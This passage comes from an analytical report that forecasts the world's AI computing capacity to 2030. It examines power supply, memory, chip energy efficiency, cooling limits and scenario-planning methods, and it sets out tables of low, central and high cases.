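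The electricity shortage is mainly American. Rui Ma, a specialist in Chinese technology, toured China's AI centers and found that people there treated electricity as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). But China's plentiful power does little for American developers, and export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can run with it.

### Paying for faster power

Epoch AI's researchers think these difficulties add expense and delays but will not stop the growth. In December 2025, Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so a developer that can't get a cheap grid connection can afford an expensive alternative. On a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, Epoch AI's researchers described "energy bottlenecks" as companies complaining about having to pay double.

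*Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that power generation makes up about 7% of a data center's cost. In Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW training run, the buildings and racks cost $24 billion per gigawatt, so generation would cost about $1.7 billion per gigawatt, and paying double for it would add another $1.7 billion. The racks alone cost $15 billion per gigawatt. If they last five years, leaving them idle wastes $3 billion a year, so the more expensive power would pay for itself if it started about seven months sooner.

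The argument depends heavily on the 7% figure. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power infrastructure to cost about 40% as much as the GPUs by 2030. If that means $6 billion per gigawatt, paying double makes sense only if it avoids a wait of at least two years. Waits in Virginia are up to seven years, so some developers would still pay double.

Some data center developers are already generating their own power on site. In Memphis, xAI rented gas generators small enough to move by road so that it didn't have to wait for the grid. Kauf counts 47 GW of planned on-site gas projects for US data centers. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that only about a fifth of such projects have started clearing land or building. It expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030.

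The IEA calculates that an operator generating power on site needs to install 30–70% more capacity than the site uses, because AI data centers need reliable power and their load varies. If Kauf's 47 GW is generating capacity, it could supply about 28–36 GW of data centers. Servers can also change their load by more than half of rated capacity within a second, so sites need batteries to smooth the swings.

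A developer that pays more can get a turbine before other customers, but the total supply grows only after manufacturers expand. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas will be faster than the grid for data centers at large scale. Workers may also be scarce. Stargate's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, employs more than 5,000 people, and *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that labor might become the worst shortage.

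Using existing power plants more fully may be the cheapest option. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid would have room for another 76 GW if data centers partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. That cut equals 22 hours a year at full load, or 44 hours at half load. This depends on data centers cutting back at the right times, and Ostrovsky notes that they would already be doing so if it were easy. Utilities would also have to build the connections.

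Memory seems to have been the tighter limit in 2026. Large customers would have had little reason to offer SK Hynix money for production lines if they expected the chips to sit in warehouses. CSIS's claim about unpowered chips may well be true of some companies and regions. Power could still become the tighter limit later, since the baseline requires about 520 GW more and the sources that can be added fastest are small.

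### Power capacity to 2030

Forecasts for the US give some idea of what suppliers and developers consider possible. Anthropic expected the country's AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Ostrovsky writes that the sector's demand could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, close to the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025. The Information cites bank projections of 100 GW or more by 2030, and one of over 300 GW from RAND, a research organization. Most of these figures describe demand, and Anthropic has an interest in persuading the government to expand supply.

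Other countries will add a large share. The IEA put US data-center electricity use at 540 kWh per person in 2024, or about 185 TWh for 340 million people. That was 44% of the world's total, and the Base Case implies about the same share in 2030. AI is probably more concentrated in the US than other computing is.

The table adds up the capacity that suppliers could provide for AI in each case. The on-site figures start from the IEA's range, and the high case assumes that most of the US pipeline gets built. The figures for flexible connections use part of Ostrovsky's 76 GW. The figures for firm grid connections and other countries are judgments.

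| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place at the end of 2025 | 30 GW | 30 GW | 30 GW |
| New firm grid connections in the US | 20 GW | 50 GW | 110 GW |
| New on-site generation, mostly in the US | 15 GW | 25 GW | 40 GW |
| New flexible grid connections in the US | 5 GW | 20 GW | 60 GW |
| New supply in other countries | 30 GW | 75 GW | 160 GW |
| **AI power capacity at end of 2030** | **100 GW** | **200 GW** | **400 GW** |
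| Growth per year | 1.27x | 1.46x | 1.68x |
| Stock it can run (H100-equivalents) | 360 million | 720 million | 1.4 billion |

If two-thirds of today's capacity is in the US, the US totals are about 60, 115 and 230 GW. The low case is close to EPRI's forecast, the central case is close to Ostrovsky's, and the high case is below RAND's.

The central case is well above the IEA's projection. If AI data centers drew 60% of their capacity on average, they would use roughly 900 TWh in 2030, nearly as much as the IEA expects for all data centers. The low case suits readers who trust the IEA's view of construction delays. The main reason to use the central case instead is that AI's power capacity has been roughly doubling each year, and the central case already assumes that growth will slow to less than half that pace.

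Even the high case falls short of the 550 GW that the baseline needs. The last row assumes that computing per watt continues to improve by 40% a year and that each H100-equivalent needed 1.5 kW at the end of 2025. If each needed only 1.2 kW, as the lower multiplier for servers and cooling implies, the same power would run a quarter more of them, raising the high case to about 1.8 billion H100-equivalents.

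## Estimating the heat limit: energy per operation and cooling

All three electricity cases assumed that computing per watt would keep improving by 40% a year. Nearly all of a chip's electricity becomes heat, so whether this can continue depends on how little heat each operation can release. Heat also limits how closely operators can pack chips, and therefore how short the links between them can be.

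### Switching power and Dennard scaling

A transistor and the wire attached to it store a little electric charge. Each time a signal goes from 0 to 1 and back, the circuit stores that charge and then drains it, and the energy ends up as heat. For a whole chip:

- switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge stored per volt, and frequency is the number of clock cycles per second. Activity is the fraction of the capacitance that the chip charges in a typical cycle, often about 10%.

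In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when designers shrink transistors and lower the voltage in proportion. If every length falls to 0.7 of its old value, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. It then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its old power and takes up half the area, so each square millimeter produces as much heat as before. This rule, known as Dennard scaling, let designers double the number of transistors in each generation and run them 40% faster without making the chip hotter.

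Dennard scaling ended around 2005 because designers could no longer lower the voltage much. As the voltage at which a transistor turns on falls, the current it leaks when off grows exponentially. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else follows Dennard's rule, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so heat per square millimeter doubles every generation. If the frequency also stays fixed, the increase is about 1.4-fold. In slides for other engineers, the processor designer Naffziger (2006) wrote that scaling "doesn't bail us out any more" and that power limits clock frequency to about 4 GHz.

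### Forecasts of clock speed

Chip companies published their expectations in a joint document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The chip-industry website Design & Reuse reported the clock speeds in the 1999 edition, and slides by Kahng (2002) reproduce those in the 2001 edition. The table compares them with ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007), in gigahertz:

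| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | – |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | – |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | – | 19.3 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| 2022 | – | – | 14.3 |

Clock speeds have stayed at roughly 4–6 GHz since 2005. Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.8 GHz that year, so the 1999 forecast for 2005 was only about 10% too high. The 2001 forecast for 2016 was five to seven times too high. Roadmap figures were partly targets for the industry, and ITRS (2001) warned that better manufacturing alone might not sustain past gains in performance. But the table still showed clock speed growing about 21% a year until 2016.

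The roadmap's 2007 edition cut its assumed growth rate to about 8% a year, partly to keep each chip within 200 watts. That was still far too high, and by 2013 the roadmap assumed 4%.

Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. If a designer lowers both voltage and frequency by 20%, a core's power falls to 0.8³, or about half, of its original level. Two such cores then use about the same power as the original one and do 1.6 times as much work. This helps only if programmers can divide the work between the cores. From 2007, the ITRS assumed that the number of cores would double every second generation.

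AI programs are very easy to run in parallel because most of their multiplications don't depend on one another. An H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, less than half the clock speed of Intel's 2005 processor, but it does about 540,000 operations in each clock cycle. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, but transistors per chip and operations per second kept growing.

### Koomey's law and AI chips

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s. This trend, known as Koomey's law, slowed to a doubling every 2.6 years after 2000, around the time Dennard scaling was breaking down. Over a decade, the old rate multiplies efficiency by 83 and the new one by 14.

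| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in general | until 2000 | 1.56x | 1.57 years |
| Computers in general | after 2000 | 1.31x | 2.6 years |
| GPUs, 32-bit | about 2008–2023 | 1.29x | 2.7 years |
| Leading AI chips, 16-bit | until 2024 | 1.40x | 2.1 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.34x | 2.4 years |
| Nvidia chips, 8-bit | 2022–2026 | 1.28x | 2.8 years |

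The 40% figure for AI chips comes from Epoch AI, which still gave roughly that rate in its late-2026 overview. AI chips probably improved faster than GPUs in general because designers added circuits that only multiply blocks of numbers. One instruction to these circuits can start thousands of operations, so the chip uses less energy on control. Designers can't repeat most of that gain once such circuits perform nearly all the operations.

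The last row is a calculation from gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post that relays figures from SemiAnalysis. Operations per watt rose 47% from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, to Blackwell, and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, a combined factor of 2.7 in about four years. The second increase was larger, but two increases are too few to show that progress is accelerating.

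Nvidia advertises far bigger gains. *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that Blackwell produces up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper, and Rubin up to 10 times as many as Blackwell. Because these figures count tokens rather than operations, they include the effects of 4-bit numbers, faster memory and better links, and "up to" refers to the most favorable workload. Energy Magazine (2026) reports a gain of up to 100 times from Blackwell to Rubin, which conflicts with Nvidia's claim. None of these numbers can replace the growth rate of operations per joule in a forecast of H100-equivalents.

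The same caution applies to research goals. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI training and inference to become 1,000 times as efficient in ten years, which means roughly doubling efficiency every year. If chip efficiency improved by 40% a year, it would contribute a factor of about 29 over the decade, and better models and software would have to provide the remaining factor of about 35.

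### How much room is left

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

- minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 K), the bound is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation, about 240 million times the bound. This comparison exaggerates the gap because one operation erases many bits, but most of the gap has other causes.

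A switch that used only the minimum energy would often flip by accident, because the random motion of heat involves similar energies. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a reliable switch needs between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, about 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound. (CMOS is the technology behind nearly all of today's processors.)

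Each operation also needs many switches. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has at least 300 transistors, and about 30 of them switch in a typical operation. Real chips need many more transistors for control, storage and other number formats. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per cycle. Even if only a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still about ten times the minimum for a 16-bit multiplier.

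Wires take still more energy. Their capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimeter since at least 2007, and Ho and colleagues infer that an H100 has roughly 240 nanometers of wire per transistor. Charging that much wire to 0.7 volts takes 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, about 8,000 times Landauer's bound. Moving data farther takes more energy. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit operation, and reading one bit from ordinary DRAM takes over 30 times as much.

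Lowering the voltage would reduce the energy used by both switches and wires, since that energy depends on the square of the voltage. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues consider 0.1 volts the lowest realistic value for a complex chip.

Leakage matters less than experts once feared. In the early 2000s, the industry roadmap predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then introduced FinFETs, transistors whose control electrode wraps around the current's path and shuts the current off more completely. An H100, which uses FinFETs, loses around 0.01 watts to leakage, compared with about 520 watts if its transistors leaked as much as older ones.

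Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a plausible range, drew random values thousands of times and calculated the maximum efficiency each time. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

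| Estimate of the limit | Efficiency relative to the H100 | Years at 40% a year | Date reached, counting from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below | 41x | 11 | 2033 |
| Middle | 207x | 16 | 2038 |
| One standard deviation above | 1,040x | 21 | 2043 |

The ranges behind this estimate are judgments. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, there would be four times as much room for improvement, or about four more years of progress. The estimate also excludes processors that compute inside memory, use light, or recover the energy stored in their circuits. Engineers have worked on such designs for decades without replacing CMOS, so they are more relevant to the 2040s than to 2030.

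Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop efficiency gains within the worked example's five years, but progress could slow long before reaching them, as it did after 2000. If efficiency stopped improving, electricity could eventually become the main cost of computing, but only if chips also got much cheaper. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years.

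### Removing heat from a rack

Cooling is an engineering problem with known solutions. The flow of air or water needed to carry heat away is:

- flow = heat / (heat capacity per unit volume × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1,200 joules for each degree it warms, and a liter of water absorbs about 4,200. The table is based on air warming by 15 degrees and water by 10. An ordinary server rack draws about 10 kW, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack draws about 120 kW. In 2025 Nvidia announced a 600 kW rack for a later version of Rubin.

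| Rack power | Air needed | Water needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 0.55 m³ per second | 0.24 liters per second |
| 120 kW | 6.6 m³ per second | 2.9 liters per second |
| 600 kW | 33 m³ per second | 14 liters per second |

The front of a rack has an area of about 1.2 square meters. To cool a 120 kW rack, air would have to pass through it at 5.5 meters per second. A 600 kW rack would need air moving at about 28 meters per second (100 km/h). Fan power grows with roughly the cube of the flow, so five times the flow would take about 125 times as much fan power. Enough water to cool the 600 kW rack could flow through a pipe 10 cm wide at under 2 meters per second.

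For this reason, the densest AI racks use liquid cooling. Pumps send water or another coolant through metal blocks called cold plates, which sit on the chips. The coolant gives up its heat to a second water loop that runs outside. Energy Magazine reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems can use water at 45 °C, which removes the need for chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool water below the outdoor temperature. Outdoor air is nearly always cooler than 45 °C, so large radiators with fans can cool the water enough.

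Operators can also cool by evaporating water, which saves electricity. Evaporating one kilogram absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so a 1 GW site that lost all its heat this way would use about 36 million liters of water a day. Warm-water cooling with dry radiators avoids most of this water use.

Other industries routinely get rid of gigawatts of heat. A nuclear plant that generates 1 GW of electricity, for example, releases about 2 GW of waste heat. Operators who can't cool a dense rack can also spread its chips over more racks, though this requires longer links. Cooling therefore limits how many chips can share short copper links more than it limits the total number of chips in the world.

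### Heat inside the chip

An H100 releases 700 watts of heat from about 8 square centimeters of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimeter. The heat passes through the silicon, a layer of thermal paste or metal, and the cold plate before it reaches the cooling water. Each layer adds to the temperature difference between the transistors and the water.

Running coolant through channels in the silicon removes most of those layers. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford cut channels into silicon and removed 790 watts per square centimeter, about nine times what an H100 produces. Manufacturers have mostly avoided the method because the channels are hard to seal, can clog, and weaken the chip. Much hotter chips would give them a reason to solve those problems.

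Stacking makes heat harder to remove. Four layers of logic like the H100's would release about 340 watts per square centimeter through the same surface, and the lower layers would have to send their heat through the upper ones. Heat also affects memory stacked on logic, because DRAM loses its stored charge faster when hot. Above about 85 °C, DRAM usually has to refresh its data twice as often, while logic can run at up to about 100 °C.

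But stacking also saves energy because it shortens the wires between memory and logic. Chen and colleagues write that AI systems now spend more energy moving data than computing with it, and they propose dense stacks as a main route to their 1,000-fold goal. If stacking two layers halved the energy per operation, the pair would produce no more heat per square centimeter than one layer does now. Whether stacking saves enough energy to offset the added heat depends on how much of a chip's energy goes into moving data that the stack would bring closer.

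### Data centers in orbit

Companies including Google and SpaceX have proposed data centers in orbit, where solar panels can receive sunlight almost all the time. Cooling is harder there than on the ground. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The radiator area follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

- area = heat / (number of sides × 5.67 × 10^-8 × T⁴)

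A perfect radiator at 300 K emits 459 watts per square meter from each side. With both sides radiating, it takes about 1.1 square kilometers of radiator to emit 1 GW, ignoring heat absorbed from the Sun and Earth. If each square meter of radiator absorbed 200 watts, the area would rise to 1.4 square kilometers. At 350 K, the area without absorbed heat falls to 0.6 square kilometers.

These areas don't rule the idea out, since generating the same gigawatt would take about 2.5 square kilometers of 30%-efficient solar panels. The difficulty is launching and assembling so much hardware. At an illustrative 5 kg per square meter, the 300 K radiator alone would weigh about 5,400 tonnes, roughly 13 times as much as the International Space Station. Moving a tenth of the 200 GW in the central electricity case to orbit would take 20 such radiators, plus the panels and the computers. Orbit is therefore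 very unlikely to add much capacity by the end of 2030.

### Efficiency growth to 2030

In the worked example, heat matters mainly through its effect on computing per watt. The low case assumes growth close to the slowest trends measured since 2000. The central case keeps the 40% assumed so far, and the high case adds faster progress on chips and some savings on cooling and other equipment. Cooling and power losses add about 20% to the power used by an AI data center's computing equipment, so eliminating them would be a one-time gain, equivalent to less than 4% a year over five years.

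| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per watt, growth per year | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| Computing per watt, 2030 relative to 2025 | 3.7x | 5.4x | 7.6x |
| Power capacity per H100-equivalent at end of 2030 | 0.40 kW | 0.28 kW | 0.20 kW |
| Stock that 200 GW can run (H100-equivalents) | 500 million | 720 million | 1.0 billion |
| Power capacity for the 2.0 billion baseline stock | 790 GW | 550 GW | 390 GW |

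The central case can be checked against Rubin's efficiency. An H100 needs about 1.75 kW, including the power for servers, cooling and other equipment. If Rubin does 2.7 times as much computing per watt as an H100, and the other equipment uses the same share of power, Rubin needs about 0.65 kW per H100-equivalent. To reach the central case's average of 0.28 kW, the chips running at the end of 2030 would have to be 2.3 times as efficient as Rubin. Operators would have bought most of those chips in 2029 and 2030, about three years after Rubin first shipped, so efficiency would have to improve by about 32% a year after Rubin. The same calculation gives 17% a year for the low case and 49% for the high case.

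## Combining the limits into scenarios

On the central estimates, memory would allow 850 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and power would allow 720 million. Averaging the two would make no sense, because every chip needs both. The usual method is to calculate what each limit allows and take the smallest:

- power limit = power capacity × operations per joule
- memory limit = total memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity
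- chip limit = number of chips made × peak speed
- useful compute = the smallest of the three

At the end of 2025, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents had a combined peak of 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Epoch AI put their total memory bandwidth at 70 million TB per second, or 7.0 × 10^19 bytes per second. Work therefore has to do about 300 operations per byte to reach the peak. Work that does only 100 can use 7.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a third of the peak, and more power plants would not speed it up. These figures are for 16-bit operations. At 8 bits, reaching the peak takes nearly 600 operations per byte.

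The power limit also comes to 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP/s, but this is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI calculated the 30 GW from the chips. The size of the stock is easier to check. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which Epoch AI says were roughly 40% of the world's supply. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that implies a world total of about 21 million H100-equivalents.

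For the world as a whole, the rule gives an upper bound, because spare bandwidth on one chip can't help another. Suppose half the chips do 600 operations per byte and the other half do 100. The first half runs at full speed and the second half at 35%, so together they reach about two-thirds of the peak. The average is 350 operations per byte, for which the rule would wrongly predict full speed. Applying the rule to each kind of work separately and adding the results is more accurate.

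### Growth rates, levels and slack

The most common mistake is to assume that computing supply grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. A teaching calculator from Stanford University works this way. Its default growth rates are 45% a year for chip production, 35% for interconnect, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, so it labels energy as the binding limit and gives 15% as the growth of computing supply. At that rate, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would reach 40 million by the end of 2030. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, it would pass 40 million in about nine months.

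Part of the problem is that the rates measure different things. The memory and interconnect rates describe improvement per hardware generation, while the chip and energy rates describe growth in totals. Doubling the number of chips doubles total memory bandwidth even if no chip improves. The calculator also leaves out energy efficiency. If computing per watt rises 40%, 15% more power can run 61% more computing. The calculator's web page calls it a "pedagogical toy" and warns that the factors are not independent.

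Even with consistent units, an input's growth rate doesn't show how much of it AI already uses. In its 2024 study of the limits on AI training, Epoch AI assumed 15% growth for US data centers as a whole. AI had only about 3 GW of their capacity, roughly 8%, so AI's capacity could grow 47% a year by taking most of the new supply.

If AI's need for an input grows faster than the supply, the slack runs out after:

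- years until the limit binds = ln(1 / share in use) / ln(growth of need / growth of supply)

AI used about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025. If its need grows 1.85x a year, as the baseline requires, and supply grows 1.12x, AI would need the entire supply after 4.2 years. That supply growth is near the middle of the 5–20% range in Epoch AI's study. AI also used about 90% of the HBM in 2025. If its need for HBM grows 2.1x a year and supply grows 1.65x, it would need the entire supply after about five months. HBM would therefore run short almost four years before wafers, even though its supply grows much faster.

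### Substitution, price and lead time

The minimum rule assumes that computing needs its inputs in fixed proportions. That is nearly true over a few months, but over several years users can often replace a scarce input with a plentiful one. A developer that is short of chips or power can train for longer. Epoch AI's study allows for runs of two to nine months, so the number of chips needed for the same total computation can vary by a factor of 4.5.

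A site that can't get more power can increase its output by replacing old chips. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that a Rubin chip delivers 2.2 times as much memory bandwidth per watt as an H100. Replacing a working H100 is worthwhile if the Rubin earns more per watt after purchase and running costs than the H100 earns after running costs alone. Matsuoka estimates that this happens when customers pay more than about $0.11 per petabyte read from memory. A shortage that raises the price customers pay therefore speeds up replacement, unless it also makes new chips much more expensive.

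Price also determines whether AI companies can take capacity from other users. Apple took about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2023, and Epoch AI thought Nvidia could outbid it because AI chips have high margins. Outbidding other buyers for electricity is harder because US regulators supervise what utilities charge. American coal plants ran at about half their capacity in 2024, down from 70% in 2008, but AI companies can use the spare capacity only if utilities are allowed to sell it and can deliver it.

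Once there is no spare capacity left to buy, a limit lasts about as long as it takes to build new supply. The US added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, and Epoch AI considered power easier to expand than chip manufacturing, where a few companies control the critical steps. Power could therefore limit computing first and still be the easier limit to remove, if construction starts three to five years before the power is needed.

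Epoch AI expects a shortage of chips to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. The number of tasks people give to AI could then keep growing quickly even while the stock of chips grows slowly.

### Sampling a range for each limit

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030. For every input, such as the growth of chip production, the researchers chose low, middle and high values and fitted a probability distribution to them. They sampled from these distributions many times and calculated the largest possible run each time. The table gives the resulting 80% intervals.

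| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP |

For power and chips, the study also estimated how much one developer could use. It assumed that the leading company would have a third of the total and use 80% of that for training, or 26% of the total. With 30 GW available for AI in the US, the largest training run could draw about 8 GW.

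Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible, with power the first limit reached and chip manufacturing the second. It presents this figure as a judgment about feasibility, not as the median of the lowest limit. The order of the limits depends on a cautious assumption that the power supply would grow no more than utilities and independent analysts had forecast. Epoch AI assumed this because it could not tell how far an all-out effort might expand the supply.

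Taking the lowest of several uncertain limits gives a lower figure than considering each separately. Suppose power and chips each have a 50% chance of allowing a run of a certain size. If the two are independent, the chance that both allow it is 25%. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 34%, and if they always rise and fall together, it is 50%.

Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the growth of data-center power and the growth of chip production, because investors who pay for one will probably pay for the other. It used the same positive figure for power growth and the length of training runs, which looks like a mistake. Its stated reason is that developers will train for longer when power is scarce, but that implies a negative correlation. Longer runs would then partly make up for a power shortage, narrowing the range of outcomes.

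### Comparing demand with a fixed supply

All four of those limits concern supply. Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, looked at whether buyers will want all the capacity that companies have announced. He held that capacity fixed and calculated:

- growth in demand for bandwidth = growth in tokens × (1 − yearly fall in bytes per token)

Announced capacity grows about 2.6-fold from 2026 to 2029. If token use doubles every year and the bytes needed per token fall by 30% a year, demand grows 1.4x a year, or 2.7-fold by 2029, and capacity stays full. If token use grows only 1.5x a year, with the same fall in bytes per token, demand rises by 16% over the three years and operators use less than half of their capacity.

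| Case | Growth in tokens per year | Fall in bytes per token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6x, slowing to 2x by 2030 | 30% | Demand is 20 times capacity by 2031 |
| Base | 2.2x | 30% | Capacity stays nearly full |
| Downside | 3x, slowing to 1.1x by 2030 | 35% | Demand peaks around 2028 |
| Worst | 2.5x, slowing to 1.2x or less | 40% | Demand peaks in 2027 |

Matsuoka points out that real companies would build more in the best case and cancel projects in the worst, so these results show whether companies would face pressure to build more or less. A purely physical analysis would miss that computing stops growing in the two lower cases because nobody wants to pay for more of it, even though memory and power are available.

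### Scenarios as stories

Scenario planning began with narratives. At RAND in the 1950s, Herman Kahn wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and escalate. He wanted to draw attention to causes and to the points where someone could still decide differently.

Pierre Wack brought scenario planning to the oil company Shell, whose managers considered scenarios in which oil prices rose sharply before the 1973 crisis. Wack separated events that were already certain from those that were still open. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. In computing, it is nearly as certain that a memory plant not under construction by the end of 2026 will produce little before 2028. It is still uncertain whether investors will be paying for AI chips in 2029.

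More recent narratives often have a numerical model behind them. The compute forecast for the *Europe 2031* scenario builds on Dean's and puts AI computing at about 370 GW by 2031. Annual growth slows from 2.2x to 1.25x, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. By its estimate, these machines could make enough chips for 390–430 GW of AI computing between 2026 and 2031 if half their capacity went to AI.

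### Whether to attach probabilities

Planners in Shell's tradition usually refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, warned that managers who were given probabilities would prepare only for the most likely scenario. He also warned against writing exactly three scenarios, because readers treat the middle one as the forecast.

Climate researchers had a similar argument after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 without saying how likely each one was. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, objected that policymakers would have to guess the odds with less knowledge than the experts. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, so researchers can't derive the probabilities from repeated measurements.

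Schneider's objection seems stronger for computing. A company deciding whether to sign a ten-year power contract has to act on some view of the odds, even if it never writes them down. But probabilities are useful only if the outcomes are clearly defined and don't overlap. Matsuoka gives five scenarios probabilities that add up to 100%, including 25% for a crash and 12% for a split between American and Chinese markets. He also says the split could happen within several of the other scenarios. If so, the numbers can't be the probabilities of five separate outcomes. The figure for the crash went from 15% to 30% and then down to 25% over five rounds of revision, so it is best read as a rough opinion.

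Vivid detail also makes stories seem more likely, when it should make them seem less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1982 on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. A computing scenario with five events, each 70% likely given the ones before it, has a 17% chance of happening as written.

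Defenders of narrative scenarios reply that stories help people prepare for events and find contradictions, and should not be read as predictions. Forecasters can also keep stories and predictions separate by writing the stories without probabilities and assigning probabilities to a single measurable quantity, for example by estimating the chance that AI power capacity exceeds 200 GW at the end of 2030.

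### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

The three scenarios below start with 30 GW of power capacity and 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million of which were added in 2025. In each, yearly additions grow 2.5x in 2026, the rate Epoch AI measured despite the memory shortage.

| | Trend continues | Memory binds until 2028 | Power binds from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the computing that chip makers can add, 2027–2028 | 2.5x a year | 1.5x a year | 2.5x a year |
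| The same, 2029–2030 | 2.5x a year | 2.5x a year | 2.5x a year |
| Growth in computing per watt | 1.5x a year | 1.4x a year | 1.4x a year |
| Power capacity at end of 2030 | 400 GW | 250 GW | 200 GW |
| Useful compute per H100-equivalent, 2030 relative to 2025 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Binding limit at end of 2030 | Power, narrowly | Chips | Power |
| Stock in use at end of 2030 (H100-equivalents) | 2.0 billion | 835 million | 720 million |
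| Useful compute, in 2025 H100-equivalents | 2.0 billion | 760 million | 650 million |

The fifth row allows for slow links between chips. The calculation also assumes that memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent stays at about 3.5 TB per second. Rubin would have 3.7 TB per second per H100-equivalent if its memory bandwidth reaches 22 TB per second and it is six times as fast as an H100.

The next table gives the calculation for each year, in millions of H100-equivalents unless marked GW. The stock in use is the smaller of the last two figures in each group.

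| End of year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues: power capacity (GW) | 60 | 110 | 190 | 290 | 400 |
| Chips that makers can supply | 53 | 137 | 345 | 866 | 2,170 |
| Chips that power can run | 60 | 165 | 428 | 979 | 2,030 |
| Memory binds until 2028: power capacity (GW) | 60 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Chips that makers can supply | 53 | 103 | 178 | 366 | 835 |
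| Chips that power can run | 56 | 131 | 274 | 512 | 896 |
| Power binds from 2028: power capacity (GW) | 60 | 105 | 140 | 172 | 200 |
| Chips that makers can supply | 53 | 137 | 345 | 866 | 2,170 |
| Chips that power can run | 56 | 137 | 256 | 440 | 717 |

The trend continues only if memory, power, efficiency and data links all reach their high estimates. Suppose the first three each have a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all three do would be 0.1% if the outcomes were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. They are probably correlated, because heavy spending on AI would raise all three, but even then this scenario is much less likely than any one of its assumptions.

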